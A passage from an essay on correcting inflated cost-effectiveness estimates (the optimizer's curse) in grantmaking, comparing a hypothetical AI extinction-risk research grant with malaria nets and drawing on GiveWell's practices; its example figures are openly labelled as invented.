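| Defences | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.2 | 1,000 |
| Bed nets | 2,000 | 500 | 0.8 | 1,800 |

After the correction, the research falls from four times as good as the nets to slightly worse. But if the standard deviation of the error in its estimate were 2,000, its corrected value would be 2,400 and it would still be better than the nets. The decision therefore depends on how much the staff trust the estimate.

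The result also depends on the shape of the prior. The table assumes a normal distribution, under which a grant that saves 8,000 people is practically impossible. If a few grants are many times better than the rest, the correction should be smaller. GiveWell notes that the same method works on logarithms. If the staff trust the prior and the estimate equally on that scale, the middle estimate for the research is √(8,000 × 1,000), or about 2,800 people, which again puts the research ahead of the nets.

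A funder can bring scope insensitivity back by shrinking the wrong quantity. In GiveWell's 2011 example, the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone claims a benefit of X with an error as large as the claim. The corrected value is then X/(X² + 1), so a claim of 10 is worth about 0.1 and a claim of 100 only about 0.01. That is sensible when a stranger makes up the number, but the world's population is a known figure. Suppose ten times as many people were alive and the research reduced the risk by the same amount. Its estimated benefit and the error would both rise tenfold. With the prior unchanged, the formula would lower its corrected value from 1,700 to about 1,090, so the foundation would value the research less even though a disaster would threaten more people.

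The foundation can avoid this by shrinking the uncertain probability and then multiplying by the known number of people. In the example, it would lower its estimate of the risk reduction from 0.01 to about 0.0021 basis points. That still gives 1,700 lives saved if 8 billion people are at stake, but 17,000 if 80 billion are. If the staff believe that large disasters are harder to prevent than small ones, they should include that belief in the prior for the probability.

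GiveWell also corrects individual inputs, though for a different reason. *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* explains that staff find it easier to apply common sense to a single input than to a final result. They cut the measured effect of deworming children on adult income by 87 percent, because it comes from one study and looks implausibly large, but accept the evidence for seasonal malaria medicine more or less at face value. They also admit to missing some errors. For example, GiveWell had assumed that insecticide resistance reduces the benefit of nets by 59 percent in Chad but only 14 percent in neighbouring Nigeria. The gap probably reflected noisy tests and may have kept money from Chad.

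One critic, Noah Haber, proposed that GiveWell choose programmes by a cautious estimate of their results, such as the 20th percentile. GiveWell replied that this would penalise uncertain programmes twice, since it had already adjusted the inputs for uncertainty. The proposal would be even less suitable for AI risk, because a grant with a 10 percent chance of having any effect, and no chance of doing harm, has a 20th percentile of zero however many people it might save.

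A commenter on the forum version of *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* argues that the curse does little damage if a funder only needs to rank programmes correctly and the best ones are better by more than the errors can explain. This is a fair point about grants of the same kind, because shrinking doesn't change the order when the errors are equally large and the prior is the same. But a foundation that compares AI research with nets faces very unequal errors, and it also needs to know each grant's value to decide whether the grant meets the funding bar.

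Finding the numbers for the formula is harder. As titotal observes, nobody sees the true effects of grants, so the spread of the estimates mixes real differences with errors. A foundation can roughly separate them by asking two teams to estimate the same grants independently. If the teams' disagreements imply errors with a standard deviation of 400, and the estimates have a standard deviation of 500, the true values have a standard deviation of √(500² − 400²) = 300, and α is 0.36. This method misses any error that both teams share, such as a wrong view of how dangerous AI is. Such an error affects all the AI grants in the same direction, so it matters less for choosing between them than for comparing them with nets.

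Statisticians have long used related methods. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, says that Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar one the post's author published a year later both used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates the prior from the whole group of options.

### What to write down

Outsiders can judge a decision only if they can see which number it depended on. GiveWell's report on malaria nets is a good model. It lists every main input for a campaign in Uganda with a best guess, a range and the effect of that range on the result. For example, the yearly death rate from malaria among unprotected children could plausibly be from 0.3 to 0.9 percent, which would make nets from 8 to 21 times as cost-effective as giving people cash. The report also shows how adjustments raise the cost of averting a death from $3,400 to about $5,000,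 and has a section on how the estimate could be wrong.

A record for the extinction research could be much shorter. The entries below are invented, apart from the world's population and the price of nets.

| What to record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who counts | 8 billion people alive now, with future people in a separate calculation |
| Claimed effect | 0.01 basis points for $10 million |
| Corrected effect | 0.0021 basis points, because no similar grant has a measured result |
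| Possible harm | 20 percent chance of speeding up dangerous AI development, already subtracted |
| Comparison | Nets at $5,500 per life, from GiveWell's page of September 2025 |
| Maximum price | $9.4 million, so the institute should drop its least useful project |
| What would change the decision | An effect above 0.0023 basis points would justify the full $10 million |
| Competing proposals | 40, with an estimate for each |
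| Prediction | 70 percent chance that two leading AI developers use the method within three years |

The number of competing proposals matters because the winners' estimates tend to be more inflated when a funder chooses from a longer list. The foundation should also keep the estimates for rejected proposals, since a reader who sees only the winners can't tell whether staff applied the same standard to everyone. Staff should write down the estimates before they decide, when they have less reason to adjust the figures to support a favourite.

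GiveWell has begun to check its old predictions against what happened. In its 2023 report on nets, it called the lack of such checks a weakness. Before making the Congo grant, it compared its assumptions about past campaigns with a national survey and paid a local firm to ask households whether they had received nets. The survey showed a fall in malaria infections close to what GiveWell had predicted. An AI funder can check whether developers adopted the method, though it can't observe how much extinction risk it has removed. If events that its staff gave a 70 percent chance happen only 30 percent of the time, the funder should give their next estimates less weight.
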